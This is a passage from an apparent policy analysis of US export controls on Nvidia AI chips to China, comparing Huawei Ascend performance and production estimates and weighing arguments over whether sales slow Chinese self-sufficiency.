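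Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made the most use of the roadmap. In testimony published by his think tank, FDD, as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he tried to refute Jensen Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". Pottinger said Huawei's own roadmap pointed to a growing American advantage, and quoted McGuire's forecast in support.

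Pottinger also cited Chinese AI researchers who had spoken at a summit in Beijing four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba estimated at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the shortage of computing power. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said the main bottleneck was production capacity. Both researchers have to work with the chips China can get, though their remarks provide little evidence about the quality of any Ascend chip.

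Jon Finer, who held a similar post under President Biden, agreed with the Trump appointee, telling the same hearing that Chinese-made AI chips are neither competitive nor numerous enough to meet China's own needs. Finer (2026) relied on complaints from Chinese officials and executives about their lack of computing power and did not mention the roadmap.

Advocates were still using the comparison five months later. Feith (2026), who had worked on technology policy at Trump's National Security Council, told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and repeated McGuire's forecast for 2027. Feith added that the 950PR, which had been on sale for three months, was still behind the H100 from 2022. The 950 has about half the H100's TPP, so the claim is correct by that measure.

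The higher multiples partly reflect the choice of Huawei chip. Replacing the 910C with the 950 as Huawei's best chip multiplies any Nvidia chip's apparent lead by about 1.6, even if the Nvidia chip is the same. Huawei's decision to bring the 960DT forward could also make the 2027 forecast too high. The 960 has twice the 950's TPP, so the predicted gap would roughly halve if the chip arrives on time.

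Pottinger and Feith both took their figures for the performance gap from McGuire's analysis, so their testimony shows its influence but adds no independent support. Epoch AI made its own comparison in 2026 and reached similar conclusions, though it also relied mainly on the two companies' published specifications.

Feith used the comparison to argue for a group of bills then before the Senate. Four of them deal with different ways for China to obtain computing power:

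- The AI Overwatch Act would put limits on exports of the most capable AI chips into law and make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it approves sensitive licences.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines.
- The Remote Access Security Act would cover Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad.
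- The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in technical measures against smuggling.

Of these, the AI Overwatch Act would affect H200 sales most directly. Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, said the act would also require safeguards against military use and a guarantee that exports do not reduce the supply for American buyers. He opposed licensing any exports of advanced AI chips to China.

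McGuire's evidence supports some of these bills better than others. If Huawei's chips are weak because Chinese factories lack advanced machines, that is a good reason to tighten the limits on those machines, as the MATCH Act would. It is a less direct reason to block the H200, because someone who wants to stay one step ahead of Huawei could still support selling that chip. To use Huawei's weakness to justify a ban, opponents of sales also have to show that H200s would add a lot to China's computing power, and whether they would depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

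### What a comparison of single chips leaves out

TPP is a poor guide to how well a chip suits a particular job. *SGEMM-cube* divides a chip's speed by its memory bandwidth to find how many operations the chip must perform on each byte of data to keep its processor busy. The H100 needs about 295 at 16 bits. The same calculation at 8 bits gives 625 for the 950PR, 412 for the H200 and 250 for the 950DT. Writing an answer involves few operations per byte, which would leave much of a 950PR's processor idle. A 950DT has the same TPP but would leave less of its processor idle.

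For work that depends on memory bandwidth, Huawei is closer to Nvidia than its TPP suggests. The 950DT has half the H200's TPP but 83% of its bandwidth. Nvidia's H20 has less than a quarter of the 910C's TPP but 25% more bandwidth, so a Chinese company could reasonably prefer it for some inference.

Number formats can also favour Huawei. McGuire acknowledges that TPP leaves out the benefits of 8-bit and 4-bit floating point, but says including them would increase the American lead because Huawei's best chips lack both. That was true of the 910C, but the 950 has a 4-bit format, which the H200 lacks. For a model that works well at 4 bits, the 950's 2,000 trillion operations a second would match the H200's top speed of 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. This helps Huawei only against the H200, the older chip that Trump agreed to sell, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also support 4-bit numbers.

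Price might narrow the gap further. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei was reportedly quoting about $37,000 for a 950DT card in September 2026, and at that price the B300 would offer nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

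Software is a weaker objection to McGuire's comparison, because it has generally helped Nvidia. The results from Zuo and colleagues show that Huawei's engineers can overcome much of the company's software disadvantage for one important model, but most customers will not have a large Huawei team to help them.

The best objection is that customers can use Ascends in groups, and Huawei designs them for this. R1 is a "mixture of experts" model. Each of its main layers contains 256 specialised parts, called experts, but uses only eight of them for any one token, plus one that handles every token. Zuo and colleagues spread the work of writing answers over 160 of the 910Cs. Each 910C contains two processors, and each of the 320 processors held a single expert or a copy of one. Each processor therefore did only a small share of the work, and fast links carried the results between them. DeepSeek used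 144 of Nvidia's H800s for the same stage. At that scale, the speed of the connections and the division of the work can matter as much as the speed of each chip.

McGuire accepts that Huawei can build such systems but argues that it cannot make many of them. A linked system can make up for weaker chips only by using more of them. Matching the TPP of 1,000 H200s would take almost 2,000 Ascend 950s, even if the links between them worked perfectly.

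## Estimates of how many chips Huawei can make

Huawei's roadmap gives launch dates and speeds but no production figures, so outsiders have to estimate how many chips the company can make, a crucial number in the dispute. Their estimates for 2026 range from about 300,000 to "a few million".

The range of estimates matters because the fewer chips Huawei makes, the more each H200 adds to China's computing power relative to Huawei's own contribution. Someone who believes the highest estimate can reasonably regard the sales as a minor concession.

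### The competing figures

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, gave the best-known official estimate to a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025. According to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, he said Huawei's capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", with most or all of them going to companies in China. He also warned lawmakers not to take "too much comfort" from this, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) quotes him warning of a "false sense of security". Supporters of Nvidia sales could cite these warnings in response to opponents who cite the estimate.

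Most private estimates were far higher. A month earlier, Mizuho Securities analyst Vijay Rakesh had forecast 700,000 Ascends for 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used supplies of processors and memory to estimate a total of 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". At the end of that month, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, in a story carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

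| Date | Source | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Mizuho, in TechNode | 700,000 Ascends in 2025 | Bank analyst's forecast |
| June 2025 | Kessler, in Zafar | 200,000 or fewer in 2025 | Unpublished government assessment |
| 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, in McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 in 2025 | Anonymous sources |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 in 2025; 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese memory alone | Model of processor and memory supply |
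| September 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, in Gulf News | About 600,000 910Cs in 2026 | Anonymous sources |
| December 2025 | US officials, as reported by Bloomberg | "A few million" 910Cs in 2026 | Unpublished assessment, known from one anonymous source |
| December 2025 | McGuire | 1 million in 2026, or 2 million in the high case | Projection from public estimates |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 in 2025; 1.5 million in 2026 | Model of each source of memory |

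The estimates differ partly because they cover different chips. Bloomberg's sources were describing the 910C, while Mizuho included older models. But estimates for the 910C alone also differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make 653,000 in 2025, so the planned "doubling" to 600,000 would be a small decline by their count.

Kessler may have meant a narrower category of chips. Epoch AI suggests that the government's figure covers only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. If that includes the memory as well as the processors, even 200,000 looks high, because China made very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025.

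### Dies, finished chips and the TSMC stockpile

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the disc on which a factory prints many dies at once. A 910B contains one processor die and a 910C contains two. Another factory must package the dies with memory before they can be used, so a company can have plenty of dies and still be short of finished chips.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Huawei also had dies from TSMC, but they expected it to finish only 805,000 chips that year because it lacked the memory for more.

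McGuire repeats the argument but appears to put one of the numbers in the wrong year. He cites SemiAnalysis for a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, whereas Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese memory could support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. This affects how his scenarios look, because he presents 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, when SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that figure three months earlier.

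The dies from TSMC make Chinese production hard to measure. TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei despite the export controls. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* identifies the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* converts the dies into 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and about 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two.

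By SemiAnalysis's counts, the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained about two million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million. TSMC's dies could therefore account for every Ascend shipped in those two years. Patel and colleagues believe SMIC made a good share of the dies, but the shipment totals don't rule out that it made almost none.

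TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910C, which is consistent with this. Moolenaar cited the finding against the H200 decision. The memory from Samsung and SK Hynix was HBM2E, an older type of HBM, and both companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls. A teardown covers only the samples examined, so Huawei may have put SMIC dies in other 910Cs.

### SMIC's process and yield

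SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to make the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which slows production and increases the risk of errors. Mizuho estimated that only about 30% of 910Cs came out working.

A simple model shows how strongly yield depends on die size, if a single defect ruins a die:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same calculation gives about 18% for dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) and 35% for dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies per wafer. Each smaller die has less processing power, but the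 wafer would still deliver about twice as much processing power in total. The 70% is an assumption, so these figures are illustrative.

Analysts disagree about how much SMIC can produce. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. The 2026 supply would be enough for little more than 400,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues' estimate for 2025 alone is at least twice JP Morgan's. They put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and thought a single-digit percentage of that capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies.

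SMIC also makes phone processors on its advanced lines, and could switch some of that capacity to Ascends if Huawei or the government wanted it to. Huawei is building factories of its own. Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC would stop being the main limit on Ascend production by the end of 2025.

### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

They expected memory to become the limit on production instead. Chinese buyers had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including 11.4 million from Samsung. Seven million stacks arrived between 2 December 2024, when BIS announced controls on HBM, and the compliance deadline of 31 December. A 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

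Once its stockpile of high-bandwidth memory ran out, Huawei would depend on smuggling and on the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that Huawei could make more than five million with unlimited memory. The White House may have reached its figure of a "few million" by counting dies and giving little weight to memory.

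China's requests in trade talks support the idea that memory was the tighter limit. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become finished chips, and Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers also want some of the memory. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM alone, its output will stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

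Smuggling could raise that figure, but Huawei would probably still be far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. By then, Huawei's weaker processors would account for more of the gap, because Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory.

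### McGuire's forecast of total computing power

McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company might make by each chip's TPP. He used two sets of assumptions for Huawei, the second with twice as many chips as the first.

| Year | Huawei, median case | Share of Nvidia's computing power | Huawei, high case | Share of Nvidia's computing power | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 910Cs | Under 3% | 800,000 910Cs | About 5% | 4.5 million |
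| 2026 | 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 950s | About 2% | 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s | 4% | 6.75 million |
| 2027 | 2 million 950s | 1% | 4 million 950s | 2% | 10.1 million |

The 2026 share in the median case is half of McGuire's high-case figure. The others are his.

Huawei's output of computing power rises in both cases even as its share falls. With a TPP of 12,500 for the 910C and 8,000 for the 950, Huawei's total in the high case grows from 10 billion TPP in 2025 to 32 billion in 2027. Its total grows more slowly than its chip production, which rises fivefold, because the new chips are weaker. Nvidia's total grows roughly eightfold over the same period because it makes just over twice as many chips as in 2025 and the chips become much more powerful.

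Even if Huawei's production in 2027 were double the forecast, the share would rise only from 1% to 2%. The forecast is strong evidence against the claim that Huawei can rival Nvidia worldwide. For the H200 decision, though, it is more useful to compare the chips Nvidia would sell to China with those China could make itself.

### Three million H200s

McGuire made that comparison too, with three million H200s sold to China in 2026 and Huawei's production at the high end:

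- Huawei: 1,000,000 × 12,500 + 1,000,000 × 8,000 = 20.5 billion TPP
- H200s: 3,000,000 × 15,800 = 47.4 billion TPP

The imports would provide 2.3 times as much computing power as Huawei's chips, bringing China's total for the year to a TPP of 67.9 billion. McGuire concluded that China could not make that much on its own until 2028 or 2029. His conclusion still holds after Huawei's decision to bring the 960 forward, because even if all four million chips in the high case for 2027 were 960s, with a TPP of 16,000 each, they would total only 64 billion.

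McGuire counted only Huawei's chips, which slightly understates Chinese production. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, and reports a target of 500,000 for 2026. Each of its current chips has about a quarter of an H200's processing power, so meeting the target would add the equivalent of roughly 130,000 H200s, or 2 billion TPP.

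The result depends most on the assumption of three million H200s, a number McGuire chose as a scenario. 1.3 million H200s would only equal Huawei's high-case output, and 300,000 would add less than a quarter to it.

The export rule that BIS issued a month later made selling three million H200s to China practically impossible. Under its 50% limit, Nvidia would first have had to deliver six million H200s to American customers. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had sold four million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even if all of them had been H200s for American customers, the limit would have been two million. The actual limit must have been much lower, because the total includes H100s and sales to other countries.

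A million H200s would be a more realistic upper scenario. They would add 15.8 billion TPP, or 77% of Huawei's output in McGuire's high case and 154% in his median case. McGuire's argument still holds with that many chips, although the "two-to-three-year boost" he described would shrink. Actual shipments in 2026 were far smaller.

### What Huawei made in 2026

Huawei does not publish production figures, so the numbers for 2026 are still estimates. Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support.

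| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated number | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 6.0 billion |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, with some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 5.4 billion |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 1.9 billion |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.6 billion |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 13.9 billion |

The total has the processing power of about 880,000 H200s and is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output. It has the memory bandwidth of about 800,000 H200s.

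The smuggling estimates are the weakest part. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual rises in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls the result "highly speculative". The number of 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. But the *Wall Street Journal* separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

Revenue provides another rough check. Wu's *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. If Huawei sells 1.5 million chips in 2026, that is $8,000 per chip, slightly less than the 2025 average if it sold 800,000 that year. A lower average is plausible because half the chips in 2026 are 950PRs, which have cheaper memory. Sales of three million would imply only $4,000 per chip, which is hard to believe given the value of $16,000 per 950DT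 in DeepSeek's order.

DeepSeek's order also shows how tight supply is. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) puts the order at 160,000 chips or more. A total of 160,000 is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the chip's entire 2026 output, though it equals only about 81,000 H200s in processing power. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei might need more than a year to fill the order, and that DeepSeek would buy more chips if Huawei could make them. One source said shortages of memory and other parts would limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands in 2026, according to *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, a Ukrainian translation by Сизов (2026).

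*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports, citing a Maybank analyst, that by late November SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The 98% figure covers SMIC's advanced lines and its other work together, but it casts some doubt on SemiAnalysis's view that factory capacity had stopped being a problem. Memory supply can explain the shortage of 950DTs, but it is a less obvious limit on the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. SMIC's capacity may therefore be limiting production of the 950PR while memory limits production of the 950DT.

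### Which estimates have held up

Kessler's figure of 200,000 now looks much too low as a count of all Ascends made in 2025, though his warning against complacency has held up better. Epoch AI's figure is 800,000, and Mizuho's forecast was much closer to that. SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 is almost identical to Epoch AI's, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI relied heavily on SemiAnalysis's work.

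Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis were right about the memory shortage but too pessimistic about total output. They predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale inference, yet Huawei appears to have used it in half its chips. They estimated that Chinese HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, although the two groups assumed different chips and used some of the same data.

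The reported plan for 600,000 910Cs was probably too high, but Huawei more than made up the difference with 950s. McGuire's range of one to two million Ascends has held up well, and Epoch AI's estimate is exactly in the middle of it. The estimated total processing power, 13.9 billion TPP, also falls between his two cases of 10.3 billion and 20.5 billion.

The White House's forecast has been the least accurate. Officials expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates 430,000. Even counting every Ascend model, the total is only 1.5 million, so a million H200s would have given China more computing power than all the chips it got from Huawei that year.

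## Arguments over whether US sales slow Chinese self-sufficiency

Supporters of sales expect Nvidia's presence in China to slow the country's progress towards self-sufficiency, which would mean meeting its demand for AI chips with its own designers, factories and memory makers. They are willing to give China some extra computing power to get that delay. Opponents expect China to use the imported chips and build up its own industry just as fast as it would without them.

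### Taking revenue from Huawei

David Sacks made the market-share argument on 15 July 2025, when he defended the decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. He told CNBC that the United States should not sell China its best chips, but that the H20 was a "deprecated chip" and it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). In another interview that day, he said the sales would also weaken Huawei's efforts to gain global market share (Bloomberg, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025).

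On 17 September, the day before Huawei published the roadmap, another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, argued that American exports slow the technological growth of companies like Huawei by cutting their revenue (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). On this view, a Chinese company that can buy an Nvidia chip buys it instead of an Ascend. Huawei then has less money to develop its next chips, and its factories get less practice making them. Future Ascends arrive late or perform worse, so Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia.

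Critics doubt that Nvidia chips would replace Ascends. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said in an August 2025 discussion of the H20 decision on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that if he ran the Chinese government, he would make sure Huawei sold every chip it could make and "fill the rest with some nice Nvidia chips". Imports would then add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

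A simple model shows when Huawei would lose sales. Let D be the computing power Chinese buyers want, H the amount Huawei can make and N the amount Nvidia sells, all in the same units. If buyers prefer Nvidia and there are no other suppliers:

Ascend sales lost = N + H − D (or zero, if the result is negative)

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of about 880,000 H200s. If Chinese buyers wanted the equivalent of two million, Nvidia could sell them a million without taking sales from Huawei. If they wanted only 1.5 million, selling the same million would reduce Huawei's sales by the equivalent of 380,000 H200s and increase China's computing power by the equivalent of 620,000. Nobody knows the actual demand, but waits of more than a year for the latest Ascends suggest it is well above what Huawei can supply.

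The more Nvidia's sales hurt Huawei, as supporters hope they will, the less they therefore add to the computing power that opponents want to keep from China. An H200 that replaces Ascends adds little computing power, while one that fills a shortage does little damage to Huawei. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem with Jensen Huang in April 2026. Huang had argued both that Nvidia would win in China if allowed to compete and that China could manage without it. Asked how both could be true, he answered that customers with no better choice take the only one they have. That explains why they would buy from Huawei, but it doesn't show whether Huawei can supply them all. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, far more than Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025.

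Competition could hold down Huawei's prices even when it sells everything it makes. Huawei probably could not have raised its quoted price for the 950DT so sharply in 2026 if customers had been able to get plenty of H200s. Huawei and its suppliers also build factories for the demand they expect several years ahead, when Ascends may no longer be scarce. The revenue argument is therefore stronger for the late 2020s than for 2026.

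Losing AI chip sales might not slow Huawei much. *Backfire* (2025), a report by the US think tank ITIF that criticises the controls on Huawei, puts the company's 2024 revenue at $124 billion. Huawei reportedly earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, equal to about 6% of that. It spent an average of 20% of its revenue on research and development between 2019 and 2023, which would be about $25 billion a year at the 2024 level. It can subsidise Ascend with money from its phones and network equipment, and has received more than $30 billion from the central and Shenzhen governments to buy or build chip factories. Heim adds that the most advanced production lines usually make phone chips first, so SMIC will keep improving even if Ascend sales fall.

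Supporters also say that Nvidia can spend its Chinese revenue on research, but the company does not seem short of money. It expected revenue of about $91 billion for May to July 2026 without any data-centre computing sales to China, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. Axios points out that the US government's cut of Nvidia's Chinese sales reduces the money meant to help American companies stay ahead.

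Chinese companies might not gain most of the sales that American chip companies lose. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) models a complete break with China and estimates that it would cost US chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year. Companies in mainland China would gain about $9 billion, less than those in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan or Japan. But Huawei would probably get a larger share of lost AI chip sales, because American rules also limit what foreign rivals can sell.

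### Keeping developers on Nvidia's software

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, with a large library of ready-made routines. Chinese developers who use it don't have to learn CANN, Huawei's equivalent, so CANN has fewer users to find its faults and write code for it. That makes Huawei's Ascend chips less attractive and keeps developers on CUDA. Howard Lutnick had this in mind when he said the United States should sell enough chips that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted by Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*.

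Huang's main concern is what would happen outside China. In October 2025 he said that about half the world's AI researchers were in China and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology, according to Fortune (2025). In the 2026 interview he described what might follow if Nvidia gave up the Chinese market:

1. Chinese developers write their models to run best on Ascends.
2. Chinese companies release many of these models openly, and people around the world adopt them.
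3. Customers in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia buy the hardware that runs the models best, which is now Huawei's.
4. Huawei grows, and Chinese technology becomes the standard.

Dwarkesh Patel replied that developers can support several kinds of chips. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang said that moving a model takes a lot of work and that models run best on the chips they were built for.

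Patel also questioned the third step, arguing that customers abroad would prefer Huawei only if a model were so closely tuned to Ascends that it ran better on a 7-nanometre chip than on an Nvidia chip several generations ahead. Huang answered that design matters more than manufacturing. He said the transistors in Nvidia's chips improved by about 75% between Hopper and Blackwell, while the chips became 50 times as good. But a design lead that large should also help Nvidia win customers abroad, even if Chinese developers prefer Ascends.

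Heim expects Chinese companies to eventually make the one-time effort of leaving CUDA, as Google did when it moved to its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that Huawei is working on software to let models written for CUDA run on Ascends, which would reduce that effort. The report compares this with HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, which at first ran Android apps and later dropped Android altogether.

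The history of HarmonyOS also partly supports the case for sales. According to ITIF, Huawei was probably working on its own system as early as 2013 or 2014. Two months before the US restrictions of May 2019, a spokesperson said that Huawei's backup systems were "only for use in extenuating circumstances". Huawei launched HarmonyOS that August, and it now runs on more than a billion devices. Huawei had apparently held its own system back because it had access to Android, but it had still prepared one.

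Nvidia's software could likewise delay the move to CANN without preventing it. Heim accepts that Huawei's software will be worse if fewer people use it, but he expects Chinese companies to keep buying some Ascends as insurance against another American ban. Miller suggested they might buy the chips and put them "in the closet". If so, purchases alone would be a poor measure of how many developers were using CANN.

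### Giving Huawei a protected market

A ban on Nvidia leaves its former customers with little choice but to buy Chinese chips. Tech Policy Press argues that Huawei used this protection to expand its research, increase production and improve its chips. Huang often makes the same point by citing Nvidia's market share, which he says fell from 95% to zero. Schneider objected to an earlier version of this claim, which had the share falling to 50%. He said that Nvidia had never published the underlying numbers, and that a rival can gain share in a shrunken market without being able to meet the demand Nvidia used to serve.

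The best evidence for the protected-market argument comes from chipmaking machines. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, says that Chinese companies resisted decades of official pressure to buy domestic chips until the danger of losing foreign suppliers gave them their own reason to comply. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10–15% before the export controls to 35% by 2025. The government was also spending heavily and telling companies to buy Chinese, so the controls were not the only cause.

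This evidence is a problem for people who want to sell AI chips to China but keep restricting chipmaking machines. If bans mainly help Chinese competitors, the ban on machines should be a mistake too. They can reply that a ban backfires only when local companies can soon make a good substitute. China still has no commercial replacement for the most advanced lithography machines, whereas Huawei already sells AI chips. If so, the argument for selling Nvidia's H200 depends on how soon Huawei can supply enough AI chips.

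### Whether Beijing would support Huawei anyway

*China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December, gives the fullest reply to all three arguments for sales. Allen, an adviser at CSIS and a former Pentagon official, said that no American policy would persuade China to give up its drive for self-sufficiency. He said Beijing would keep supporting Chinese suppliers and telling customers to use them, however much business those suppliers lost to Nvidia.

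China set targets for its chip industry in its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015. Before Washington restricted sales of AI chips in 2022, the Communist Party had also ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace all foreign technology within three years. Allen also points to solar cells and electric vehicles, where Chinese companies caught up or took the lead without American export controls to spur them. Tesla's Shanghai factory helped Chinese carmakers by training workers and developing local suppliers, which now serve Tesla's rivals.

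These industries show that China can catch up without a ban, but a ban could still affect how quickly it does so. The comparison with Tesla is also imperfect. Tesla builds cars in China with Chinese parts, while TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so SMIC would not learn how to manufacture H200s from their sale to China.

Allen cites a 2024 forecast by Bernstein, an investment research firm, that China would probably meet its goals for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for chipmaking equipment. He concludes that progress depends more on how difficult a technology is than on whether the United States controls it. The newer CSIS figures count against his conclusion, because Chinese toolmakers' 35% share in 2025 beat the official target of 30%, even though American controls on chipmaking equipment are especially strict.

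Allen tests the argument that sales discourage Chinese investment by imagining that the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy the technology and keep funding its own shipyards, because it could never count on the supply. Allen admits that the example is extreme. Because only the state buys submarines, it also leaves out the customers who matter most to Sacks and Huang, companies such as Alibaba and Tencent that buy AI chips for commercial reasons and may prefer Nvidia's.

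Beijing can still overrule them. Rhodium Group notes that regulators can use security reviews, procurement standards and environmental rules to keep foreign chips out. One energy-efficiency rule already barred new installations of the H20, though officials had not enforced it. American officials' public comments may have made Beijing more willing to use these powers. According to Tom's Hardware, the *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had intensified China's effort to move away from foreign chips. By 12 December 2025, Sacks himself was unsure the strategy would work because he believed China was rejecting the H200 (interview in Bloomberg, *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025).

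### Machines and memory as the real limits

Opponents of sales also argue that Huawei is limited by access to chipmaking equipment and memory, and that more revenue would not change this. According to Allen, SMIC ordered one of the most advanced lithography machines in April 2018, but export controls blocked the delivery. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the ChinaTalk debate, Heim said that if he were negotiating for China, he would ask for HBM before H20s because it would improve China's own chips.

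If this is right, Huawei will progress at about the same pace whether or not Nvidia sells to China. Opponents of sales can use this argument to answer Sacks, but to prove that sales are harmful, they must also show that China would put the extra computing power to dangerous or competitive use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that case at the same event as Krishnan, saying that even older American chips help China improve its models. Miller points out that chip sales help Nvidia but give American AI companies stronger competitors. Huang asks why one part of the American AI industry should lose a market to protect another.

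Sacks hoped the sales would contain Huawei, but McGuire adds that they could help it compete in other countries. China now needs nearly all its Ascends at home, but it could export some if it had plenty of H200s.

The limits on machines may also weaken over time. CSIS mentions reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built an advanced lithography machine with parts from older Dutch ones, though a working prototype is still far from ready for production. Hsu, of the Hudson Institute, another US think tank, thinks China's main constraints have already moved to electricity, data centres, cooling and networks. Huang, by contrast, says China has fully powered data centres standing empty. If Hsu is right, H200s would add less than their full computing power, because China would have trouble putting them to use.

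### Selling older chips and keeping the newest

Sacks and Lutnick both proposed a compromise in which Nvidia would sell China chips good enough to compete with Huawei's but keep its best for other customers. Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best". Quartz quotes him as saying that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, so the United States had to stay one step ahead.

Rhodium Group found in July 2025 that the policy of selling US chips to slow Chinese self-sufficiency rests on several assumptions. Chinese customers must care more about performance than about the risk of another ban, and Beijing must let them buy. Washington must keep its controls on chipmaking machines and continue to obstruct Huawei abroad. It must also be willing to sell China better chips as Huawei improves, and to accept that China will have more computing power for running AI models.

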